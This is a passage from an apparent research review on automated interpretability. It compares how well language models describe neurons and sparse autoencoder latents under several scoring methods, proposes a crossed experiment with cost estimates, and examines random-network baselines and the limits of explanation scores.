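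A more serious limit is that the scores leave out many latents that are rarely active. In ten million tokens, 30 per cent of the larger Gemma SAE's latents were active no more than 200 times. Many of them could not have been active in enough passages to give the explainer forty and the scorer another hundred. If all of these latents scored at chance, which is the worst case, including them would lower the median for Llama 70B's descriptions from 0.76 to about 0.68, and for Llama 8B's from 0.70 to about 0.61, almost level with the 0.62 for neurons. That is pessimistic, because a rare latent can have a clear meaning, and some neurons must also be in the top 32 too rarely to test. Published averages usually leave out rare latents too, so the omission matters less for explaining why published scores rose than for judging how much of a network an SAE makes describable.

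### Explainers of 2023 and today

When published scores began to rise, the explainer was the early 2023 version of GPT-4. Llama 8B and Llama 70B are imperfect stand-ins for that model and its successors, since both were released in 2024 and they differ mainly in size. Llama 8B is probably weaker than the original GPT-4, and today's best models are much stronger than Llama 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study's range of explainers therefore starts and ends too low in capability.

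If GPT-4 would have described Gemma's latents as well as Llama 70B did, and its successors would do as well as Claude, then switching from the older explainer to the newer one changes the score for latents from 0.76 to 0.75 and the score for neurons from 0.62 to an unknown value z. By the rule above, the explainer gets as much credit as the units only if z reaches 0.76, which means the newer explainer would have to score as high on neurons as the older one did on latents.

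The evidence about z conflicts. When Lee and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores on random neurons rose by at most 0.03, which suggests that stronger models explain neurons only slightly better. But Choi and colleagues obtained fairly good simulation scores for neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose neurons barely beat chance in the table above. They selected among 25 descriptions and tested on more strongly activating passages, and either choice could explain the difference. Han and colleagues used a newer explainer, GPT-5, but only on latents, so their results can't be used to estimate z.

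### An experiment with every combination

Measuring each effect requires a *crossed* experiment, in which every explainer describes every kind of unit. All the units should come from the same layers of one subject model. Untreated neurons, neurons restricted to the top 32 per token, SAE latents and transcoder latents would cover the main changes. Gemma 2 9B is a convenient subject because SAEs for all its layers are already public. The explainers should describe a neuron's positive and negative values separately, as in Choi and colleagues' work.

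Four explainers would be enough for a start: the 2023 GPT-4 or a model of similar strength, Llama 8B, Llama 70B and one of the strongest current models. For each unit, all four should see the same passages in the same format, and each should write one description. One scorer should judge every description on the same test passages. Because the choice of passages can change scores so much, the procedure should be run on five draws of passages, with a new random seed for each unit so that errors cancel across units instead of shifting all their scores in the same direction.

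With 500 units of each kind, this design could measure the interaction precisely enough to be useful. Let s be the standard deviation, across units, of the change in a unit's score when the explainer changes. If s is the same for neurons and latents and n is the number of units of each kind, then

standard error of the interaction = √(2s² / n)

For s = 0.10 and n = 500, this is about 0.006. The missing score currently allows an interaction anywhere from −0.05 to 0.06, and those two extremes would be easy to tell apart. The calculation uses averages, so the experiment should report them alongside medians.

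If better units produced the rise in scores, neurons described by the strongest current model will still score below latents described by GPT-4. If better explainers produced it, those neurons will score above those latents, and the gap between neurons and latents will shrink as explainers improve. There may also be a large positive interaction, in which stronger models raise the scores of latents a lot and those of neurons hardly at all. In that case, neither better units nor better explainers alone could have produced most of the gain.

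Testing whether changes in measurement produced most of the rise requires scoring the finished descriptions again with OpenAI's 2023 procedure. If those changes did, the newest descriptions of latents will score only slightly above GPT-4's descriptions of neurons on that procedure, and much higher only on later tests.

The experiment would be cheap. Testing four explainers on 500 units of each of four kinds, with five draws for each pairing of unit and explainer, would produce 40,000 descriptions. In July 2024, EleutherAI priced a million descriptions at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scoring costs more because each description is tested on many passages. At the same prices, scoring a million batches of five passages by either detection or fuzzing costs $125 with GPT-4o mini and $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A test on 200 passages takes 40 batches per description,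 so running both tests would take 3.2 million batches and cost about $400 or $8,100, depending on the model.

| Item | At GPT-4o mini's price | At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 40,000 descriptions | $6 | $136 |
| Detection and fuzzing, 200 passages each | $400 | $8,130 |
| Simulation, 100 passages | about $600 | about $12,200 |

The simulation figures assume that simulation costs six times as much as detection, as Paulo and colleagues estimated. Their figure of 17,000 input tokens for detection on 100 passages roughly matches EleutherAI's batches, which come to nearly 16,000. Descriptions would cost somewhat more than the table shows, because forty passages make a longer prompt than the one EleutherAI priced, but they would total less than $700 even if the prompt were five times as long. An explainer priced at ten times Claude's rate would add about $340 for its quarter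 of the descriptions at the original prompt length.

Without simulation, the work would cost roughly $400 to $9,000, depending mainly on the scorer. An open Llama model would fall near the lower end. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude. At the same ratio, scoring with Llama instead of Claude here would cost about $1,200. These estimates exclude the computing time needed to record activations and to train any transcoders that are not already available.

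Explainers that run experiments would take longer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say in their agent's instructions that a full cycle of describing, testing and revising takes 10 to 15 minutes per latent. At that rate, one cycle for each of the 2,000 units would take between 330 and 500 hours in total, though many could run at once. Adding an agent would show whether experimentation helps neurons as much as it helps latents.

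A much smaller experiment could directly measure the historical explainer effect on neurons. OpenAI has already published GPT-4's descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. A current model could describe 500 of those neurons from the same five excerpts, and one scorer could judge both sets of descriptions on new passages. Detection and fuzzing on 200 passages would cost about $10 with GPT-4o mini or $200 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The current model would have to use OpenAI's original prompt, since Lee and colleagues showed that the prompt alone can change which explainer looks better.

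## Why stronger explainers seem to stop raising the score

The choice of explainer had a small effect on scores for Gemma's latents because the gains stopped early. Llama 70B's descriptions scored higher than Llama 8B's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scored no higher than Llama 70B's. If this pattern holds in general, better explainers could add little once models reached Llama 70B's level. But scores can level off for several reasons, and not all of them imply that stronger explainers write no better descriptions.

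Llama 70B may already describe these latents about as well as any short phrase can, so that the remaining gap to a perfect score comes from the latents and the scorer. Or better descriptions may exist but get the same fuzzing and detection scores as adequate ones. Or forty short passages may contain too little information to support a better description. Different possibilities may apply to different latents, but they lead to different predictions.

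| Why the curve is flat | People who read the same passages | A harder test | A new kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions are as good as they can be | Tie with good models on every test | Good explainers stay level | No gain |
| The test is too easy | Tie on easy tests, may lead on hard ones | Better explainers pull ahead | Gain may show only on hard tests |
| The evidence is too thin | Tie with good models on every test | Good explainers stay level | The same explainer improves |

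Alternatively, Llama 70B and Claude may be about equally good at this task, or the prompt may have suited Llama better. Paulo and colleagues say that Claude's descriptions might have scored higher if they had optimised the prompt for Claude.

### People as a benchmark

In 2023, people were still ahead. Bills and colleagues had contractors write explanations of neurons, and OpenAI reported that even GPT-4's were worse.

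On sparse latents, whether human descriptions outscore those from models depends on the test. Paulo and colleagues collected human descriptions of 100 latents. The descriptions' median scores were 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, within 0.01 of both Llama 70B and Claude. On simulation, people scored 0.36 and Claude 0.30. That 0.06 gap is twice the one between Llama 8B and Llama 70B on the same test. This is the pattern to expect if fuzzing and detection, the easier tests, were hiding differences between explainers.

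The evidence is thin, though. The paper reports simulation scores of 0.32 to 0.39 for people and 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude, and labels these ranges as the middle half of the latents. The ranges look too narrow to be that, since the individual simulation scores it quotes run from 0.04 to 0.73. If they are margins of error for the median instead, the human lead barely exceeds the noise. On fuzzing, a sample of 100 latents gives a standard error of about 0.02, so a small human lead could have gone undetected.

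Choi and colleagues got the opposite result on neurons, where automated descriptions had higher simulation scores than human ones. Four experts each described a few neurons, and the one with consistently higher scores, a co-author of the paper, then described 100. This annotator saw the same passages as the explainer, could test a draft on the simulator before revising it, and took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. The automated description scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons with the trained simulator and on 65 with the untrained one, where automated descriptions averaged 0.38 and human ones 0.34.

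The annotator wrote three drafts per neuron on average, while the explainer wrote 25, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring draft from each. This shows that writing many descriptions and selecting one can beat a careful person, but not that the model's typical description is better than a person's. The human and automated scores also tended to be high or low on the same neurons, so something other than the writer's skill must limit both, whether the neuron, the passages or the simulator.

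Other comparisons suggest that human performance isn't a fixed ceiling. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, which used GPT-3 to explain sparse components of the older language model BERT. Its descriptions scored higher than human ones on the method's own test. In the MAIA study of artificial vision units, judges slightly preferred the agent's descriptions to those written by people with the same tools.

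### How an easy test hides a better description

Suppose a latent is active only on the question mark in a web address. One explainer describes it as "web addresses" and another as "the question mark in a web address". The test uses equal numbers of active and inactive 32-token passages, and every active passage contains a ten-token address.

Both descriptions get a perfect detection score as long as the inactive passages contain no web addresses. They also get a perfect fuzzing score, because the marks fall on part of an address in the active passages and on ordinary words in the others. In simulation, the vaguer description leads the scorer to predict activity on ten tokens when only one is active. The correlation is then

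r = √[(1/63) × (54/10)] = 0.29

while the precise description scores 1. Replacing the first explainer with the second would raise simulation by 0.71 and leave the other two scores unchanged.

Detection becomes harder if some inactive passages closely resemble active ones. Let h be the share of inactive passages that only the better description correctly rejects. Inactive passages count for half of balanced accuracy, so the better description scores h/2 higher. If h is one in a thousand among randomly chosen passages, the difference is 0.0005, which is far too small to measure. If h is one half, the difference is 0.25.

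Paulo and colleagues suggest finding near misses among passages that activate other latents with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish a latent from its neighbours. But they did not score different explainers on such passages, so we do not know how much more a stronger explainer would raise the score on them.

Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the study, but that doesn't show it can separate two decent descriptions of the same latent. The ratings covered descriptions of 81 different latents, so a test could agree well with them by ranking well-described latents above badly described ones.

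Another flaw in some fuzzing tests is that a scorer can do well without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 scoring runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects descriptions of latents. Most active passages there are 17 tokens long and have the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. The site does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code.

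If scorers relied on the position cue, good and bad descriptions would score alike and the curve would be flat for that reason. There is little sign that they do. Scorers rarely followed the cue when it disagreed with the correct answer, though this happened in only 16 items per scorer. On natural text cut at random points, which removes the cue, one commercial scorer reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This suggests that descriptions carry information, at least for that scorer.

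### A poor description or a poor unit

A low score may mean that the description is bad or that the unit has no simple description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures instead of one to try to distinguish these cases.

For *clarity*, a language model writes passages that fit the description. Let P be the probability that one of these activates the unit more strongly than a random natural passage does. The score is

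G = |2P − 1|

so it is 0 if the written passages do no better than random ones, and 0.6 if they win 80 per cent of the time. *Responsiveness* uses the same formula, but on natural passages that the model has sorted by whether they express the concept. *Purity* again measures whether the strongest activations fall on passages that express it. *Faithfulness* measures how much more often the concept appears in the subject model's output when the researchers change the unit's activation.

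One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because natural passages that strongly activate the latent contain the word. Clarity is low because the description leaves out the idiom, which a model asked to write about belts will seldom use. Another latent's description captures its main concept, but the latent also activates strongly on unrelated text, so purity is low. Puri and colleagues conclude that this latent is polysemantic.

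The second diagnosis is less certain than the first. Under the paper's own definition, a good description of a unit with several unrelated topics lists them all. Low purity can therefore also mean that the explainer left out a topic, and checking this would require a better description.

They also compared explainers on latents from Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
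|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Clarity keeps rising beyond Llama 70B. It increases by 0.04 from the 8B to the 70B model and by another 0.07 from the 70B model to GPT-4o. Responsiveness and purity, which use natural passages like detection does, rise by only 0.02 and 0.03 between the 70B model and GPT-4o. This again suggests that scores based on natural passages understate the improvement.

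G doubles every difference in P, so the gain in clarity looks larger than an equivalent gain in a fuzzing score. On a scale where chance is 0.5, the gain is about 0.035. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because a closely related model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the test passages from GPT-4o's descriptions. Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to twenty also raised clarity, from 0.53 to 0.61, about as much as replacing Llama 70B with GPT-4o.

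Many latents had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, which means their descriptions were roughly right but too imprecise to produce text that activated them. A better explainer could still improve these descriptions. On average, latents scored lower than neurons on clarity (0.57 against 0.67) but higher on purity (0.69 against 0.61).

Clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the number of SAE latents rose from about 16,000 to 65,000, whereas Paulo and colleagues found higher fuzzing scores for their wider SAE. Puri and colleagues suggest that a wider SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes each latent harder to describe. Fuzzing may not penalise a description that also fits a neighbouring latent, because a random passage is unlikely to activate that neighbour. The two studies used different subject models, however, so this explanation needs a direct test.

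Simulation is a harder test than fuzzing, but it also misses some flaws in descriptions. Among the neuron descriptions published by Choi and colleagues, the 10% with the highest simulation scores did only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and did worse on purity. Choosing descriptions by simulation score can therefore raise the score more than it improves the descriptions.

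How much a better explainer raises the score depends on the test. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, the best descriptions beat Llama 8B's by 0.06 on fuzzing. On simulation, people wrote the best descriptions, which beat Llama 8B's by 0.10. A harder test might also widen the gap between neurons and latents, so explainers would not necessarily account for a larger share of the overall gain. That share cannot be calculated for simulation because the study's comparison of neurons with latents does not include simulation scores.

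### What the explainer never sees

Unlike clarity, faithfulness stays between 0.17 and 0.19 for every explainer from Llama 8B upward. None of these explainers was given information about how the latent affects the model's output, so a stronger one could infer little more about it. In a separate comparison, Puri and colleagues tested descriptions based on the tokens that a latent makes more likely. These scored higher on faithfulness than descriptions based on passages (0.29 against 0.21) but much lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.57).

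Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this more widely. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

- passages that strongly activate the unit;
- tokens that the unit's direction favours when one applies the model's output layer to it;
- tokens whose scores change most when researchers amplify the unit.

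For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. A description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the subject model wrote text. A judge then had to pick this text from three sets, the other two of which came from amplifying different units, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

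Passage-based descriptions generally did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by large margins. Combining all three kinds of evidence did best overall. On Gemma 2, the combination beat the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent on both tests. For example, one unit is active in sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war. Only the two facts together suggest that it represents expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war".

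Too little evidence can therefore limit even the score on inputs. But part of the gain may come from length, because combined descriptions were often longer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a longer description gives a model more chances to write a sentence with at least one activating token. The descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score also still scored highest on the input test for Llama's neurons.

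*Intervention scoring*, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, also measures whether a description fits a latent's effect. They have the subject model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the latent amplified. The scorer then estimates how probable the description z is after each text:

S = average of [log p(z | amplified text) − log p(z | normal text)]

If the description "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.06 after the amplified text, that pair contributes log 3, or about 1.1. A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat one word, which would make the intervention trivial to describe. To prevent this, the researchers compare interventions that change the model's next-token predictions by the same amount.

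One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score is 0.6. Across latents in that layer, fuzzing and intervention scores have a slight negative correlation, so some latents that are hard to describe from their inputs have effects that can be described. The explainer in this experiment was only Llama 8B, so for such latents, showing the explainer their effects may help more than using a larger model.

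Short passages also leave out information. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token passages to miss patterns that depend on longer text. Changing the length slightly made little difference, but that is weak evidence about latents that need hundreds of tokens. In their web corpus, 15 per cent of the larger SAE's latents were never active when the subject model read the text in pieces of 256 tokens. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, the share fell to 5 per cent. Perhaps a tenth of the latents therefore need more than 256 tokens of context, and the usual test cannot score them. Describing them would require fewer passages per prompt or a more powerful explainer, so stronger models may help most with these latents.

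Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a latent when none are known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B latents that Neuronpedia listed as never active and wrote prompts based on the latents' effects on the output. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the latents in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the beginning-of-text marker, so they do not show what the latents respond to in ordinary writing.

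Work on images gives a clearer example of evidence that would mislead any explainer. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that responds to tangled branches. The images that activate it most also contain birds, and an explainer given only those images described it as a bird on a branch. The paper's steering method instead adds the latent's direction to a vision model's activations while that model processes a blank image, then prompts the attached language model to describe the image. For this latent, the description was branches with berries.

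Combining the strongest images with this intervention worked better than either alone. With Gemma 3 27B as the explainer and only the active parts of each image visible, an image made from the description activated the latent more than a random image did with probability 0.788, up from 0.723. Descriptions from the intervention alone also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. All three models are smaller than Llama 70B, so these results don't cover the range where the fuzzing curve is flat.

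More evidence of the same kind seems to add little, since Paulo and colleagues got no higher scores with sixty passages than with forty. Han and colleagues found that experiments do help GPT-5, but they did not vary the model. Van der Ben and colleagues compared only two small explainers. The top explainers in the two main comparisons, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both date from 2024.

Newer work has also begun to use harder tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to explain latents, and evaluates them on generative accuracy and on input and output tests. To find out whether the curve is still flat for the strongest models of 2026, researchers would have to compare them with Llama 70B on these harder tests and on fuzzing and detection, first giving every model the same passages and then letting them experiment. If the newer models lead only when they can experiment,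 the passages were limiting the scores. If they lead with the same passages but only on the harder tests, fuzzing and detection did not capture the difference.

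## Whether sparse units are better understood or only easier to grade

Latents score higher than neurons when the same model describes both. This may be because latents have cleaner meanings, so a short description fits them better. Or latents may only be easier to grade, because most are active so rarely that even a loose description distinguishes the passages that activate them from random text. If they are only easier to grade, the gap in scores is still real, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers understand networks better.

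### Good recall and poor precision

One unit in OpenAI's 2023 work is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that fits every "stop" still gets a high score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to argue that OpenAI's score depends too much on *recall*, the share of the unit's active passages that the description fits. It depends much less on *precision*, the share of passages fitting the description on which the unit is active.

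Suppose a detection test has ten active passages and ten inactive ones, and the scorer answers yes whenever it sees "stop".

| Inactive passages | Correct yes answers | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random ones without "stop" | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five random, five with "stop" in other phrases | 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Ten with "stop" in other phrases | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

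A test with random inactive passages nearly always looks like the first row. If one passage in a thousand contains "stop", and a tenth of those contain one of the two phrases, the description's precision in ordinary text is only 0.1. But the chance that at least one of ten random inactive passages contains "stop" is about 1 per cent. With a hundred inactive passages, the chance is about 9 per cent, and a single false alarm would lower the score by 0.005.

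Rarer units make the problem worse. Let a be the share of all passages on which a unit is active, and b the share that its description fits. If the description fits every active passage, and the scorer applies it perfectly, then

precision = a / b

expected detection score = 1 − ½ · (b − a) / (1 − a)

Precision depends on the ratio of a to b. The score depends on the difference between them, which is tiny whenever both are small.

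| Invented unit | a | b | Precision | Expected detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active on many passages | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Latent for every "stop" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Latent for "don't stop" and "can't stop" | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9995 |

The neuron's description is five times as precise as the narrow latent's but scores lower. The two latents show that when a wider SAE splits one latent into several narrower ones, the explainer can keep writing "stop", and precision then falls tenfold while the score hardly changes. Gao and colleagues warn that this kind of failure gets worse as SAEs grow. Paulo and colleagues agree, and add that most of their latents are active in less than 0.1 per cent of the text.

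Measuring precision properly requires scoring a lot of text, which was too expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. Gao and colleagues instead improved Neuron to Graph, a cheap method whose descriptions are short token sequences, some with wildcards. For a passage that activates a latent, the program finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then swaps individual tokens for padding to test which ones matter. It builds each description from up to 16 active passages and measures recall on another 16. Precision and recall vary widely between latents. One published example has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another has 0.06 and 0.05.

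On GPT-2 small, these descriptions generally worked best for SAEs with more latents in total and fewer active at once. So sparser latents were easier to describe even when false alarms counted against the description, which is hard to explain as a grading effect. Gao and colleagues also used the descriptions to predict the latents' activations, rebuilt GPT-2's activation vectors from those predictions, and measured how well the model then predicted text. Wider and sparser SAEs also did better on this test.

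But the method captures only very simple patterns, so it does not show whether English descriptions of abstract latents are precise. Gao and colleagues also sampled the latents' activations at random and judged that many, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

### What rarity alone is worth

If rarity alone were enough for a high score, equally rare but meaningless latents would score well too. Three groups have tested latents from wholly or partly random networks, each randomising a different part. Paulo and colleagues used a random SAE on an ordinary trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ordinary models but kept one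 part of each SAE at or near its random starting values.

| Baseline | Subject model | SAE encoder | SAE decoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | Random | Random | Median fuzzing score of 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained SAE |
| Heap and colleagues | Random | Trained | Trained | Fuzzing scores often similar to those for a trained model |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | Trained | Random, with learned thresholds | Trained | About 30% of latents score above 0.7 |
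| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained | Close to its random start | Mean detection score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a trained SAE |

An explanation score depends only on a latent's activations, and the encoder determines when the latent is active. In these experiments, scores are low when the encoder is random and high when it is trained, even if the decoder or the whole subject model is close to random.

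The random SAE is the most direct test of rarity. Its latents activate about as rarely as those of the larger Gemma SAE, so the inactive passages are equally easy to reject, yet its median detection score was 0.54, barely above chance. Rejecting inactive passages earns at most half of the available points. If the scorer rejected all of them, it would have recognised only 8 per cent of the active passages for the random SAE, compared with 48 per cent for the trained SAE, which scored 0.74. To be recognised, active passages need to have something in common that a description can name, and rarity does not provide it.

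Rarity could still account for part of the gap between latents and neurons. Paulo and colleagues evened out how many neurons and latents were active at once, but not how often each unit was active. They counted 32 of the 14,336 neurons in each Gemma 2 9B MLP layer as active on each token, so the average neuron is active on 0.22 per cent of tokens. The average latent in the larger SAE is active on about 0.03 per cent. The smaller SAE is a fairer comparison because typically 35 to 50 of its roughly 16,000 latents are active on a token, which makes its average latent active on 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tokens. Its latents still score 0.11 higher than the neurons on both fuzzing and detection.

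Most of the unit effect on Gemma therefore remains when the two kinds of unit are about equally rare, so it is unlikely that latents score higher only because they are rarer. The match is rough because individual units vary widely around these averages, and the comparison does not show that the descriptions are precise.

### Clear latents in untrained models

Heap and colleagues' results pose a bigger problem for treating a high score as a sign of understanding. They trained SAEs on several versions of each of a set of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the ordinary trained model, and another was the model before any training. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

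The control was the trained model, given a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token had appeared before. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions. On the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low.

A random network can still have describable latents because it preserves information about its input. Suppose that an input vector is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

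Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same entries of z are active. Real networks apply nonlinear functions, which break this exact relation, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random nonlinear networks also produce sparse structure. If each token has a consistent vector, an SAE can therefore learn to detect particular tokens even when the network has learned nothing.

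Many of the published examples from random models are latents active on a single token, such as "small", "tasks", or "Stark" (as in Starkville and Tony Stark). These latents are easy to understand, but they reveal little more than which word the model has just read. The explainer, Llama, still did not always describe them correctly. It described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, when the exact answer was the token itself.

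To measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity. If pₜ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token t in its strongest passages, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The entropy of a latent's activity across tokens is 0 bits if it is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where more abstract concepts are expected. It tended to be lower in random models and did not rise in the same way. Trained models also had some latents with both high entropy and high scores, so the explainer had found a pattern linking many different tokens. An average explanation score does not show this difference between trained and random models.

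Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models. They suggest that language is a special case because its concepts are already sparse in the text, whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare. They also cite Bricken and colleagues as showing that explanation scores separate trained from random one-layer models, but in that study the test of output effects separated them, not the explanation scores.

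These results undercut the inference from a high average score to the claim that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. They do not undercut the unit effect, because Heap and colleagues did not score neurons, and a latent for the word "small" is easier to describe than a polysemantic neuron. The researchers say that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones, but that average scores are not enough to show it.

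### Partly random autoencoders

The experiments by Korznikov and colleagues seem to challenge the unit effect more directly because the subject models are trained. In the main comparison, SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. GPT-4o mini described 200 latents of each kind from up to 15 of the passages that activated them most strongly, then classified 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. A fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and one with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88.

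But the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r. It can therefore take the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so d can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that the SAE needs. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given target would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given concept's direction. That rules out an exact match but allows a substantial partial one.

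More importantly, the encoder was free to learn, so a latent with a near-random decoder direction could still be active on a well-defined set of passages. The frozen-encoder version randomises when latents respond, apart from a learned threshold, and its scores were much worse. Roughly 30 per cent of its latents still scored above 0.7, more than one would expect from the random SAE of Paulo and colleagues. The learned thresholds may explain some of the difference, and the studies also used different models and explainers. On the narrower question of describability, the frozen-encoder version's lower scores support the unit effect, because learning when to be active made latents easier to describe.

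The study is better evidence against treating latents as the model's own concepts, because it shows that an SAE can reconstruct most of the variance in activations without finding most of the directions that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial activation vectors generated from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts in language are, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

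Trained SAEs had a clearer advantage in tests on real models than the headline comparison suggests. They reconstructed activations significantly better than partly random SAEs in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 at picking out a concept such as sentiment with a single latent, and in 20 of 30 at changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They did not test transcoders.

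### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an intruder test to test whether readers can recognise a pattern in a latent's activity without a description from an explainer. The reader sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The test highlights the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder. The reader has to pick the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

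The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and averaged 65 per cent. If a reader either recognises the pattern or guesses blindly, accuracy is

g + (1 − g)/5

where g is the share of trials in which the reader recognises the pattern. An accuracy of 65 per cent then corresponds to a g of 56 per cent. For the strongest activations, accuracy was 78 per cent, or a g of about 73 per cent. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent and one in seven below 30. Many latents therefore have a pattern that people can see without a written description, but a sizeable minority do not.

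Across the latents, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, 0.69 with fuzzing scores and only 0.50 with detection scores. Some of the disagreement is noise, because people saw just 10 to 20 trials per latent, but a detection score still seems to be a loose guide to whether a person can see the pattern. A model's ability also matters even when it has nothing to write, as Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27 per cent.

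A variation of the test suggests that many latents do not have a single fixed meaning. All five passages activated the same latent, but one activated it more strongly or more weakly than the rest. If the latent stood for one yes-or-no concept, the odd passage would be hard to find because activation strength would carry no extra meaning. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among strong ones 51 per cent of the time. It did no better than chance at finding a strong passage among weak ones, so strength does not simply measure how much of a concept is present either.

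The intruder test does not use an explainer, but its negatives are still easy. For the "don't stop" unit, a reader could spot an unrelated intruder by noticing that "stop" is highlighted in the other four examples, without noticing "don't". An intruder with "stop" in another phrase would be harder to find. Paulo and Belrose also did not test neurons, so their results show that many latents are recognisable, but not that they are more recognisable than neurons. Running the same test on neurons and latents that activate equally rarely, with intruders that contain the same words, would address both points.

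### Whether clearer latents are more useful

Another way to check an explanation score is to see whether it predicts how useful the latents are for tasks such as steering. In steering, researchers amplify a latent while the model writes so that its concept appears in the text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by accuracy on a detection-style test of 1,000 latents from each SAE, and tested steering on 100 of those latents.

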